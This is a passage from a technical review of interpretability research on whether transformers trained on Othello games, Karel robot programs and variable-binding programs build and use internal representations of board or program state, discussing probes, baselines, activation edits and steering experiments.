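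| Edit | Average errors without edit | Average errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient edit, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient edit, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Added vector, colour changed (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Added vector, disc removed (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Nanda and colleagues also found that attention in the first layer collects the moves already played, after which a linear probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" coding.

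The network also represents which discs flipped on the latest move. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs should make the network predict as if that disc had not flipped. The subtraction reduced the average error from 1.686 to 0.486, so it usually worked, though less reliably than editing the disc's colour directly.

### What a probe could score without the flips

A probe with 99% accuracy could get many squares right without any information about flips, because most of the board is empty early in the game and many discs keep the colour they had when a player placed them. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how accurate classifiers could be with this simpler information. He trained them on summaries of the moves that included who had placed each disc but were computed without simulating flips. A probe must beat these classifiers' accuracy to provide evidence that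 the network keeps track of flips.

The floor was 0.80 for black, white and empty, and 0.81 for mine, yours and empty. The ceiling is 1, because the full list of moves determines the board. Garg then calculates how much of the gap, or headroom, a probe recovers:

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The linear black-and-white probe scored 0.74, which is below the floor and gives U = −0.30, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The baseline from an untrained network was lower than this floor, since even nonlinear probes on that network were only about 75% accurate.

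The linear probe that labelled squares as mine, yours or empty scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the headroom, which is strong evidence that the activations linearly encode the effects of flips. The nonlinear black-and-white probe recovered only 45% in Garg's test, but the accuracy of about 98% in earlier papers would correspond to more than 90% of the headroom. The share recovered by this probe therefore depends heavily on its training.

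The floor depends on which simple information the researcher includes, and a richer summary of the moves might raise it. As Garg notes, the method also doesn't test whether the network uses the board.

### A board the network doesn't use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained models with one to eight layers on the same kind of random games. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes that classified each square as mine, yours or empty were about equally accurate after the first layer of the one-layer, four-layer and eight-layer models.

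To test whether the models used the board, the researchers took a partial game and two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the model on the game followed by B, then changed the activation at one layer so that the probe decoded the board that A would have produced. If the model used this board, its predictions should then resemble those it makes when A is actually played. The researchers measured the similarity between the two sets of output scores and averaged it over 50 games.

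In the one-layer model, the edits had no such effect, although the probe could decode the board position. In a four-layer model with one attention head, the edits worked much as they had in the eight-layer model. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that deep networks use the board position to choose moves, while shallow networks represent it but don't use it.

The contrast is useful but limited for two reasons. First, the one-layer model's board was incomplete. Its probe was about as accurate as the first-layer probe of the eight-layer model, which reached 90.8% and recovered only about half of Garg's headroom. Second, editing a layer's output can affect only later steps, and a one-layer model has just one, which converts activations into scores. The model might still use partial information about the board inside its only layer, where this edit couldn't reach. The result shows that the board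 readable from the layer's output has no role in the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the board at all.

The eight-layer model gives similar evidence within a single network. Edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though probes were about as accurate there as in any other layer. The network had probably finished using the board by then. This is also some evidence that the earlier edits, which changed the last layers along with others, did not work by directly raising the scores of certain moves. If they had, one would expect edits to the last layers to be especially effective.

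The edits also worked better early in the game than late. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on surface statistics towards the end.

### One board or many local rules?

The edits show that predictions depend on the colours of the discs, but not how the network computes those colours. A person would update the board after each move. OthelloGPT, which has eight layers, can't do this for a whole game, because each update would depend on the previous one and a 60-move game would need about 60 layers.

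According to an account proposed in 2024, the network instead combines many local heuristics, each a rule of thumb for a few particular squares. The working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of them. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess, since a new disc on A4 must trap something and may do so along the line through B4 and C4. But the rule ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network would have to correct it. The note demonstrates only this rule, and it is still a hypothesis that the network builds the whole board by adding up many such rules.

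Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a decision tree to every MLP neuron in the network. Each tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active the neuron will be. In the sixth layer, trees of at most four questions explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond when a particular move becomes legal along a particular line.

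To test whether such neurons matter, the researchers chose two disc patterns for each square, each of which would make a move there legal. They then zeroed the neurons that respond to one of the patterns. This should harm the prediction when that pattern makes the move legal, but not when the other one does. The second case is a demanding control because the same neurons are removed in both.

For the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of target cases and 7.9% of control cases. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of target cases, the probability didn't fall that far, so other parts of the network must also support these moves. Singh and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

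Local rules are compatible with a board representation. The network has such a representation if it encodes the board and later computation depends on that encoding, and local rules may be how it computes and uses the encoding. Many imperfect rules could all add to the same "mine" and "yours" directions, and many later neurons could read from them. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, an earlier write-up of the linear result, describes this division, in which many early circuits compute one board and many later circuits use it. The rule-based neurons fit this description, since Singh and colleagues find them mainly in the sixth and seventh layers, after the earlier layers have built up the board. The edits are hard to explain without a shared representation, because changing one square along its direction changes the legality of several moves at once.

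The heuristics account challenges the idea that OthelloGPT has learned the rules of Othello in a general form. A rule about A4, B4 and C4 doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. A network made of such rules could represent ordinary positions accurately and still make errors in rare ones, where its rules fail at the same time.

It is also unclear whether heuristics fully explain how the network computes the board. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses mechanisms that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones, which they describe as explicitly not rule-based. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, also studies how the network handles flips and defines its candidate rules by the direction of the line and the number of discs to flip.

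Nanda and colleagues found further evidence that the network has more than one way to reach a prediction. They applied the final scoring step to the activations of earlier layers, and compared the first layer where the predicted moves were all correct with the first layer where their probes could read the entire board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. The same was true when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares needed to make the moves legal. Late in the game, most empty squares are likely to be legal moves, so the network may be able to use a simpler cue.

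Editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. The network most likely uses the board alongside simpler methods. A successful edit shows that the board can determine the prediction, but the network may not always need the board to make it.

### Other architectures and illegal moves

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, error rates ranged from 33.8% to 77.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text usually didn't help and often made the results worse.

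When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, even after training on all the random games. Yuan and Søgaard take this as a sign that the models struggle to look ahead. But if each move were wrong less than 0.1% of the time, two moves predicted one after the other should contain an error less than 0.2% of the time. The higher figures may therefore partly reflect how the test asked for both moves.

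The researchers also trained a linear map to convert one model's final-layer activations into another's, to compare what the models had learned. The converted activations were highly similar to the second model's own. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the probing results. It shows that the similarity extends across architectures, but final-layer activations lie just before the output, and models that predict the same moves could have similar activations there for that reason alone. The comparison also did not involve editing the internal board.

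All this work concerns individual predictions, where errors are very rare, but errors add up over a whole game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) let OthelloGPT generate 1,000 complete games by sampling each move from its predictions, and 885 of the games contained only legal moves. They also cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which a version trained on championship games treated the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it.

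Cao and colleagues then tested whether illegal moves can be detected from the activations. They inserted three kinds of illegal move into otherwise legal games: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. A second probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was 77.6% accurate, compared with 25% by chance.

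Another method needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation shifts from one move to the next and flags shifts that are unusually small for that stage of the game. Given one legal and one illegal move, it scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time. It did better on moves that trap no discs (76%) than on moves to occupied squares (60%).

The probe can therefore decode information about legality, but it might be detecting either a signal the network computes to choose its next move or a side effect of receiving a sequence unlike any in its training data. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim and leave open whether pushing the activations towards a particular violation would make the network play an illegal move of that kind.

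## Which rules apply: models trained on two games

OthelloGPT learned one game, so the same rules applied to every list of moves. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained transformers on a mixture of two games, without labelling which game each list came from. The game being played, or game identity, is then an abstract task variable alongside the board position.

The researchers used four games, all on an 8-by-8 board:

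| Game | What happens to trapped discs | Other differences from ordinary Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | All flip | None |
| NoMidFlip | Only the two at the ends of each trapped line flip | None |
| DelFlank | All leave the board | More open starting position; looser test of legality, based on neighbouring squares |
| Iago | All flip | Scrambled tokens |

Iago has the same rules as Classic, but a fixed scrambling changes which square each token stands for. For example, the token that stands for D3 in Classic might stand for G7 in Iago.

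Each mixed model had eight layers and learned from 20 million random games of Classic and 20 million of one other variant.

### One list of moves, two boards

Suppose row 3 has a black disc on A3 and white discs on B3, C3 and D3, and Black plays E3. In Classic, all three white discs turn black. In NoMidFlip, B3 and D3 turn black but C3 stays white.

White's legal replies now depend on the game. F3 is legal in NoMidFlip, because it traps D3 and E3 between itself and the white disc on C3. In Classic the whole row from A3 to E3 is black, so F3 traps nothing. If C2 is empty and C4 is white, C2 is legal in Classic, where it traps the black disc on C3, but not in NoMidFlip, where C3 is white. (This assumes that no other line makes either move legal.)

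Chawla and colleagues call a list of moves ambiguous if it is legal in both games. After an ambiguous list s, the best prediction for the next move x combines both games:

P(x | s) = P(g₁ | s) × 1[x is legal in g₁] / n₁ + P(g₂ | s) × 1[x is legal in g₂] / n₂

Here P(g₁ | s) is the probability that the list comes from the first game, and n₁ is the number of legal moves in that game. Suppose Classic has a probability of 0.75 and five legal moves, and NoMidFlip has a probability of 0.25 and ten legal moves. A move legal only in Classic should get 0.75 / 5 = 0.15, a move legal only in NoMidFlip should get 0.25 / 10 = 0.025, and a move legal in both should get the sum, 0.175. To predict these probabilities well, a model needs information about both boards and about how likely each game is.

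### A mostly shared board

The network represents the boards of the two games in largely the same way, rather than keeping a separate kind of board for each. The researchers trained linear probes for each game to label every square as mine, yours or empty. They then edited the network's representation of the board in one game, using directions from the other game's probes. These edits worked almost as well as edits using the game's own probes.

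The directions are not identical, however. In the Classic–NoMidFlip model, they differ most for the squares that most often have different states in the two games. The probability that a square's state differs accounts for 35% of the variation in similarity between the two games' directions at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at the last layer. The "empty" directions are nearly the same in both games, because a filled square stays filled in either.

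Editing with the other game's probe can succeed despite such differences. If the Classic and NoMidFlip directions for a square have a cosine similarity of 0.8 (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular), adding a vector along the first also moves the activation 80% as far along the second. A successful edit therefore shows that the representations overlap substantially, but they could still carry different information about the two games.

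### The same game in scrambled tokens

Iago differs from Classic only in its tokens, so comparing the two games tests whether the model's board representation depends on surface form. In the Classic–Iago model, the two games' probe directions had a similarity of only about 0.03. On its own, this would suggest that the model represents the two boards in unrelated ways.

Chawla and colleagues then looked for a rotation that would turn one set of directions into the other. A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so it can show that two sets have the same internal arrangement. After rotation, the similarity was 0.98.

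That figure needs a control because a rotation of 512-unit activations has 130,816 free parameters. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same procedure. *DiffATS* (2026), a paper on generative models, derives a similar effect for random subspaces. When each subspace has a quarter as many dimensions as the full space, the best rotation removes about 44% of the distance between them, even though they are unrelated. The evidence for a common arrangement is therefore the gap between 0.68 and 0.98, which is much smaller than the gap between 0.03 and 0.98 but still large.

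This kind of inflation should disappear on data not used in the fitting. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared alignment methods on held-out points from synthetic data with a known correlation. Rotations recovered the correlation with an average error of −0.004, while unrestricted linear maps overstated it by 0.063.

The more important test in the mixed model applies the rotation while the network is running. The researchers gave the model a list of moves in Classic tokens, rotated the activations at one layer, and ran the remaining layers on the result. The model then predicted correct moves in Iago tokens.

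They measured these predictions with a score called α:

α = 1 − D(P, Q) / D(P, U)

P is the ideal distribution over next moves, Q is the model's prediction, and U gives every token the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a prediction is from the ideal. A perfect prediction scores 1, and uniform guessing scores 0. With the same rotation applied at any one of layers 1 to 7, the score stayed near the model's normal level for Iago throughout the game.

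At layer 8, the rotation worked at the start of the game but became less effective as the list of moves grew. The output of layer 8 goes directly to the final scoring step, so a rotation there can only relabel the answer. At earlier layers, the rotated activations still pass through the computations that turn a board into moves.

The result is also more convincing because Chawla and colleagues fitted their rotation to match the representations directly, rather than training it to produce correct Iago moves. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) warns against maps trained to make a network give the right output, because they can produce activations far from any the network would normally have. Such maps can even make other layers look more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself.

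The experiment shows that the model arranges its board representation in the same way whichever tokens describe the moves. But the representations of the Classic and Iago boards lie in nearly perpendicular directions, and the experimenters supply the rotation that connects them. The result therefore doesn't establish that Classic and Iago positions lead to a common internal state, which would be a functional abstraction across the two vocabularies.

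The model could also contain two separate sub-networks. Both would have to learn the same game from the same amount of data, so they could easily arrive at the same arrangement. This is more plausible given that Yuan and Søgaard found that a linear map can make the final activations of separately trained Othello models highly similar. The edits between Classic and NoMidFlip, which succeed without rotation, are better evidence of sharing.

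### Anchor tokens in mOthello

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (*mOthello*, 2024) studied when a model represents the board the same way across vocabularies, without a rotation. They translated ordinary Othello games into artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the squares. They then trained a nonlinear probe on games in one language and applied it directly to games in another.

When two languages had no tokens in common, the probe classified 53% of squares correctly in the new language, compared with about 97% in the language it was trained on. The researchers then added anchor tokens, which stood for the same move in both languages. Accuracy rose to 82% with one anchor and 97% with two. Some languages used several tokens for one move or named its column and row separately, and pairing one of these with a simple language required four anchors to reach 97%.

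Edits confirmed that the common board affected the model's predictions. In a model with aligned languages, editing the board with the other language's probe left an average of 0.20 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 0.19 for the language's own probe. In an unaligned model, the other language's probe left 2.75 errors, about as many as Li and colleagues had found with no edit, while the language's own probe left 0.28.

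The failure without anchors is compatible with the rotation result. A probe trained on Classic should also fail on Iago, because the directions for the two games are nearly perpendicular even though their arrangement is the same. Hua and colleagues did not fit a rotation, so their unaligned models may have had a similar correspondence that went undetected. The comparison isn't exact, because their languages had separate tokens, whereas Iago reuses Classic's tokens for different squares.

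A common representation also did not always let models apply what they learned in one language to the other. Hua and colleagues took models with eight anchor tokens, whose representations of the two languages were closely aligned, and trained them further on games in one language. The models' predictions in the other language got worse. Further training in one language improved the other only when the models had learned to answer in a single set of output tokens, whichever language the input used.

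### Estimating which game it is

In the Classic–NoMidFlip model, many lists of moves remain ambiguous for a long time, but they still contain evidence about the game. Each move in a random game is equally likely to be any of the legal ones. If n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of legal moves at successive turns under game g, the probability of the whole list is

P(s | g) = 1/n₁ × 1/n₂ × … × 1/nₜ

or zero if any of the moves is illegal. Since the two games are equally common in training, Bayes' rule gives

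P(Classic | s) = P(s | Classic) / [P(s | Classic) + P(s | NoMidFlip)]

Suppose Classic allows eight moves at some turn and NoMidFlip allows ten. Any move legal in both games has a probability of 1/8 under Classic and 1/10 under NoMidFlip. If the two games start out equally likely, one such move raises the probability of Classic to 0.56, and five in a row raise it to 0.75. No single token determines this probability, and calculating it exactly requires counting the legal moves on both boards at every turn.

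Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this probability from each layer. To measure how well a probe can do with surface features, they trained another linear probe on the raw moves, coded only by which square a player chose at which turn. This baseline is much like the floor Garg calculated for board probes.

Probes on layers 1 to 4 did no better than the baseline. Probes from layer 5 onwards outperformed it, reaching about 90% fidelity, defined as 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities. Fidelity can be high on uncertain cases even if the probe has learned nothing. For example, a probe that always outputs 0.5 has 90% fidelity when the true probability is 0.6. The improvement over the baseline is therefore more informative than the 90% figure.

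A move that is legal only in Classic should be enough to rule out NoMidFlip. In a single-game model, an illegal move is an error of the kind that Cao and colleagues detect with their probes, but in a mixed model, a move that is illegal in one game can identify the other. After a Classic-only move, the estimated probability of NoMidFlip fell most reliably in layers 5 and 6, and less reliably late in the game.

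### Steering towards one game

To test whether the model uses its estimate, the researchers subtracted the probe's Classic direction from its NoMidFlip direction and added the result to the residual stream on ambiguous lists. At layer 5, this made moves that are legal in NoMidFlip substantially more likely. The same change had little or no effect at layers 1 to 4 and a small effect at layers 6 to 8. Probes could still read game identity in those later layers, but the model may already have used it by then. Similarly, OthelloGPT had probably already used its board representation by its last two layers.

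The researchers traced the signal through three components: the MLP in layer 4, attention head 5 in layer 5, and the MLP in layer 5. Only the attention head can combine information from different turns. This fits the probe results, in which estimates first beat the baseline at layer 5.

They then steered this head on unseen ambiguous openings and measured how the model divided probability among moves legal in only one of the two games. Without steering, 0.48 of that probability went to Classic's moves. Steering towards Classic raised the share to 0.68, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. Steering a control head left the share at the baseline.

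The squares that are legal in only one game differ from opening to opening, so a vector that favoured certain squares would be unlikely to produce this result. The control head makes general damage an unlikely explanation too. The edit probably affects how the model applies one set of rules or the other.

The effect is much stronger towards NoMidFlip. Pushing in that direction almost eliminates Classic's share, while pushing towards Classic leaves NoMidFlip with a share of nearly a third. Components other than the head may also favour NoMidFlip, or the two edits may differ in effective strength. Because the share is a ratio, it doesn't show how much probability the edited model gives to moves that are illegal in both games.

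### A changed game with an unchanged board

Steering the residual stream at layer 5 changed the predicted moves but barely affected how accurately probes read the NoMidFlip board in later layers, even for squares where the two games disagreed. If the model had replaced its Classic board with a NoMidFlip one, the NoMidFlip probes should have become more accurate.

The formula for the best prediction suggests an explanation. The NoMidFlip board is the position that the moves would produce under NoMidFlip's rules, however likely that game is. The probability of each game only determines how much weight its board should get. A model that works this way would keep information about both boards and use its estimate of which game is being played to decide between them. Changing that estimate should then change the predicted moves but not either board.

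The larger separation for squares that often conflict partly explains how the model keeps two boards in mostly the same directions. But the probes did not recover the NoMidFlip board perfectly where it differed from Classic's, and their accuracy declined as the game went on. They were most accurate at layer 5 throughout. Chawla and colleagues regard the conflict between interchangeable boards and distinct predictions as unresolved, and suggest that the model may use nonlinear mechanisms that their linear probes cannot detect.

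### When one game is almost certain

DelFlank gives a different result because it allows far more games than Classic, so a list that is legal in both is extremely unlikely to come from DelFlank. Among 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to be ambiguous at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one or so after move 12. The best strategy on a longer ambiguous list is therefore to predict as if the game were Classic.

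The Classic–DelFlank model seems to do this from an early layer. At layer 5, probes recover the Classic board from ambiguous lists with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%, although the same DelFlank probes work well on ordinary DelFlank games. The model therefore keeps much less information about the board it is unlikely to use.

Steering at layer 5, the effective place in the NoMidFlip model, had essentially no effect here. Steering at layers 2 and 3 produced about 75% of the possible improvement in predicting DelFlank's moves early in the game, and about 30% by move 30. (The caption of the relevant figure gives layers 1 and 2, perhaps because it counts from zero.)

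These early edits also changed the board. Steering at layer 1 raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probes at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%, and steering at layer 2 raised it to 75.8%. In this model, game identity seems to influence which board the network computes, whereas in the NoMidFlip model it mainly influences how the network uses boards it has already computed. More than a fifth of the squares are still wrong after steering. But steering also affects moves on lists that are almost absent from the DelFlank training data, so it is unlikely to be merely bringing back memorised games.

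Any comparison between the two models is tentative because Chawla and colleagues trained each with only one random seed. They also used a single architecture and never mixed more than two games. The particular layers and the attention head could differ in another run. Hua and colleagues found that this kind of variation matters when they trained models on many languages. Some groups of languages came to share a representation without anchor tokens, but the researchers could not control which groups.

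All the mixtures also contained equal amounts of the two games. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, give a reason to expect different results from unequal amounts. They trained language models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. With equal amounts of each copy, the input vectors of matching tokens had an average similarity of 0.02. When one copy made up 90% of the data, the similarity rose to 0.28, and the model learned the rarer copy as well as a model trained on about twice as much of that copy alone.

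The amount of data for each rule can also determine whether a model learns the rule at all. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained transformers on two rules that generate each number in a sequence from earlier ones. Adding a little data from one rule could stop a model from generalising on the other, but adding enough could help it generalise from what would otherwise have been too little data.

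## What a program does: models trained on program text

Commands in a program change a machine's state according to fixed rules, much as moves in Othello change the board. The program's text doesn't show the states in between. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid, then probed it for the robot's state after each command.

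### Writing programs from examples

The programs use a reduced form of Karel, a language for teaching programming. It has five commands: *move*, *turnRight*, *turnLeft*, *putMarker* and *pickMarker*. The grid contains obstacles and markers, and *move* does nothing if an obstacle is in the way. The programs have no loops or conditions, so each command produces exactly one new state.

Each training text contained five random starting grids, the five final grids that one program produced from them, and then the program itself. The training set had 500,000 programs of six to ten commands. After training, the researchers gave the network 10,000 new sets of starting and final grids, and it wrote a program for each. For 92.4% of the sets, the program turned all five starting grids into the right final ones.

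The network improved unevenly during training. In the first half, it wrote repetitive programs, and about 10% were correct. At one point it answered every request with nine *pickMarker* commands. Over the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. Nearly all the improvement came in the last quarter, when variety hardly changed. As accuracy rose, its programs also became shorter on average than those it was trained on, so it wasn't simply imitating their length.

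### Reading the robot's state

The abstract task variable is the robot's state partway through a program. Jin and Rinard probed for three features of this state: the direction the robot faces, its position relative to where it started, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. They averaged the network's activations over all layers and used the geometric mean of the three accuracies as a single score.

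The score covers states that depend on commands the network has not yet written. The "next command" in this table is the one it is about to write:

| Method | State after the next command | One command later | Two commands later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Take the true state after the next command and assume it stays the same | 100 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

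These scores need careful interpretation because a probe can do well on some features with little information. For example, only one of the five commands can change the robot's position, so the robot is often still where it started after a single command.

The evidence for later states is suggestive. Only the strongest probe beats the last row of the table, by 1.7 points and only two commands ahead. But that row assumes perfect knowledge of the state, which the probes lack, and its accuracy falls much faster than theirs. A probe might also benefit from patterns in the network's programs, since a useful program rarely turns left immediately after turning right. Jin and Rinard found a further sign of planning when they made the network follow the original programs instead of its own. By the end of training, the probes were less accurate on the original programs, as expected if the activations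 contain information about the commands the network was going to write.

Over the second half of training, the probes' scores rose together with the network's accuracy at writing programs. For the probe with one hidden layer, accuracy accounted for 89% of the variation in the score. However, the researchers recorded activations only about every 5% of training, so this figure is based on roughly ten data points. Also, any two quantities that improve steadily with training will be correlated.

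The network might also have been recalling grids from its training data. Jin and Rinard tested this on the states after one to five commands. Every training program had at least six commands, so none ended that early. The strongest probe still read the direction correctly 87% to 89% of the time. This makes simple recall unlikely, though a program of six commands can have the same effect as a shorter one if some commands cancel out. Linear probes became better at reading direction at exactly six commands, and Jin and Rinard accept that the network also does some recall.

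### The probe as an interpreter

A more serious objection is that the probe itself may execute the program. The activations could contain only the starting grids and the commands so far, and a probe trained on the robot's true states might then learn what each command does and compute the state from them. Random labels like Hewitt and Liang's can't test this, because random states follow no rules that a probe could learn to execute.

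Jin and Rinard instead gave the commands new meanings:

1. Let the trained network write its programs, and record the activations.
2. Keep the commands and the starting grids, but redefine what the commands do.
3. Execute the same commands under the new definitions, which gives a new state after each one.
4. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the original activations.
5. Compare its score with that of the probe for the original states.

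If the activations contain only the program text, the new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original probe learned the original ones. If they contain the robot's state under the original meanings, the original probe only has to read that state, while the new probe has to infer the new state from one that follows different rules.

The researchers tried two sets of new meanings. One, "flip", swaps left and right. The other, "adversarial", changes what every command does: *turnRight* moves the robot forward, *turnLeft* and *pickMarker* turn it right, and *move* and *putMarker* turn it left.

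Suppose the robot starts facing north with no obstacles nearby, and consider three programs of two commands each:

| Program | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *turnRight, turnRight* | Start square, facing south | Start square, facing south | Two squares north, facing north |
| *turnLeft, turnLeft* | Start square, facing south | Start square, facing south | Start square, facing south |
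| *turnRight, move* | One square east, facing east | One square west, facing west | One square north, facing west |

If the activation contains the commands, a probe can learn to produce any column of this table. But if it contains only the original state, the top two programs produce the same activation, "start square, facing south", and no probe could get both of their adversarial states right, because those states differ. Flip is easier to recover from the original state, because a probe with access to the robot's starting direction can turn east into west by reflection.

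The scores for the state after the next command fell as this reasoning predicts:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

During the first half of training, when the network repeatedly generated the same few programs, the scores for the original and flip meanings were almost equal. The probes' high scores in this period therefore came from what the probes themselves had learned. Jin and Rinard conclude that by the end of training, the activations held information about the original states and not just a record of the text.

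### A causal model of the data

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard restate the argument with a structural causal model, which lists the variables behind a dataset and gives the rule that produces each one from its causes. For a program with commands a₁ and a₂, the model is

S₁ = f(S₀, a₁)

S₂ = f(S₁, a₂)

where S₀ is the starting grid, S₂ is the final grid, and f is the rule that applies a command to a grid. The training text contains S₀, a₁, a₂ and S₂. It never contains S₁, which is a latent variable, meaning one that helps to produce the data without appearing in it. The question is whether the network has learned to represent S₁ from the text alone.

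A probe could score well on S₁ by two routes. It could read S₁ from the activation, or it could find S₀ and a₁ there and compute f itself. Redefining the commands replaces f with another rule, g, and gives the new state S₁′ = g(S₀, a₁). The activation doesn't change, because the network never receives the new states. The score for S₁′ then estimates how much the probe can achieve by computing, and

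score for S₁ − score for S₁′

estimates how much the network contributes.

The subtraction works only if S₁′ is as easy to compute from the text as S₁. In the 2023 experiment, this is doubtful for both sets of new meanings. Under the adversarial meanings, four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two originally, so its direction is harder to track whatever the activations contain. Swapping left and right avoids this problem because the number of turns stays the same. But the text also contains the final grid S₂, which f produced. If the activation encodes S₂, a probe can use it to help predict S₁, but it may be much less useful for predicting S₁′.

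One of Jin and Rinard's additional tests bears on both doubts. They blanked out the final grids, made the network follow the original programs, and probed for the state after the last command it had written. With the final grids present, the linear probe had scored 4.5 points higher on the original meanings than on flip. Without them, the gap was 0.7 points, and the gaps for the nonlinear probes were 0.3 and 0.1. The gap between the original and adversarial meanings remained large, at 9.1 points for the linear probe, and came mostly from direction, the feature that the adversarial meanings make harder. After one to five commands, the linear probe scored 9 to 25 points lower on direction under the adversarial meanings than under the original ones, but only 1 to 5 points lower on position.

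This doesn't show that the network stores only text. The training data had no blank final grids, and a probe could still do well on flip by reading the original state and reflecting it. But the difference is smallest in the comparison best matched for difficulty.

This kind of comparison can distinguish stored text from stored meaning, but even a perfect one would not show whether the network uses the robot's state. The researchers change the meaning assigned to the data, not the network's activations, so the network behaves the same way in every condition. A test of use would have to change the network's internal representation of the robot's direction and check whether the network then wrote commands that suited the new direction. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard calls it an open question whether the network uses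 its internal model to solve the task, and adds that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question".

### Following a variable to its value

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did edit activations, using programs that only assign values to variables. A short program of this kind might read:

b = 8

d = 3

q = b

f = d

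z = q

The task is then to find the value of z, which is 8. This takes three steps, from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. The assignments to d and f are distractors. The task variable is the number that the chain leads to, and it is abstract because the line "z = q" doesn't show that z is 8.

The programs had 16 assignments and a query, with chains of one to four steps. The generator favoured long chains when it extended a program, so that many distractor chains would also be long and the network couldn't succeed by choosing the longest. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs, and it answered more than 99.9% of new ones correctly.

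It reached this accuracy in three phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but not systematically the right one |
| Early lines | 1,200 to 14,000 | Rises to 56% | Prefers the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| Following chains | 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises from 56% to over 99% | Finds the answer wherever it is |

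The preference for early lines works well because the generator always puts a number on line 1, where there are no earlier variables to refer to, and long chains tend to start near the top. In the second phase, the network was more than 90% accurate when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% accurate when it was on line 2. It did worst on one-step chains, whose answer can be on any line. Five further training runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

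Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer a theory of why transformers learn surface patterns first. Attention weights at each position add up to 1, so if a surface token has a much higher score than the token that holds the relevant information, the second token gets almost no weight. The training signal that would raise its score is proportional to that weight, so it shrinks too. A score difference of 5 reduces both to about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. In a small transformer that Zhao and Du trained on synthetic code, attention moved from symbols such as "=" to the relevant variables at about the time accuracy rose sharply.

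### The route of the number

Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out how the trained network reaches its answer. For each program, they made a copy that differed only in the number at the end of the queried chain. In the example, "b = 8" might become "b = 5". They then ran the network on the original program but replaced one token's activation at one layer with the corresponding activation from the copy. If the network answers 5, that activation carried the number, and later layers used it.

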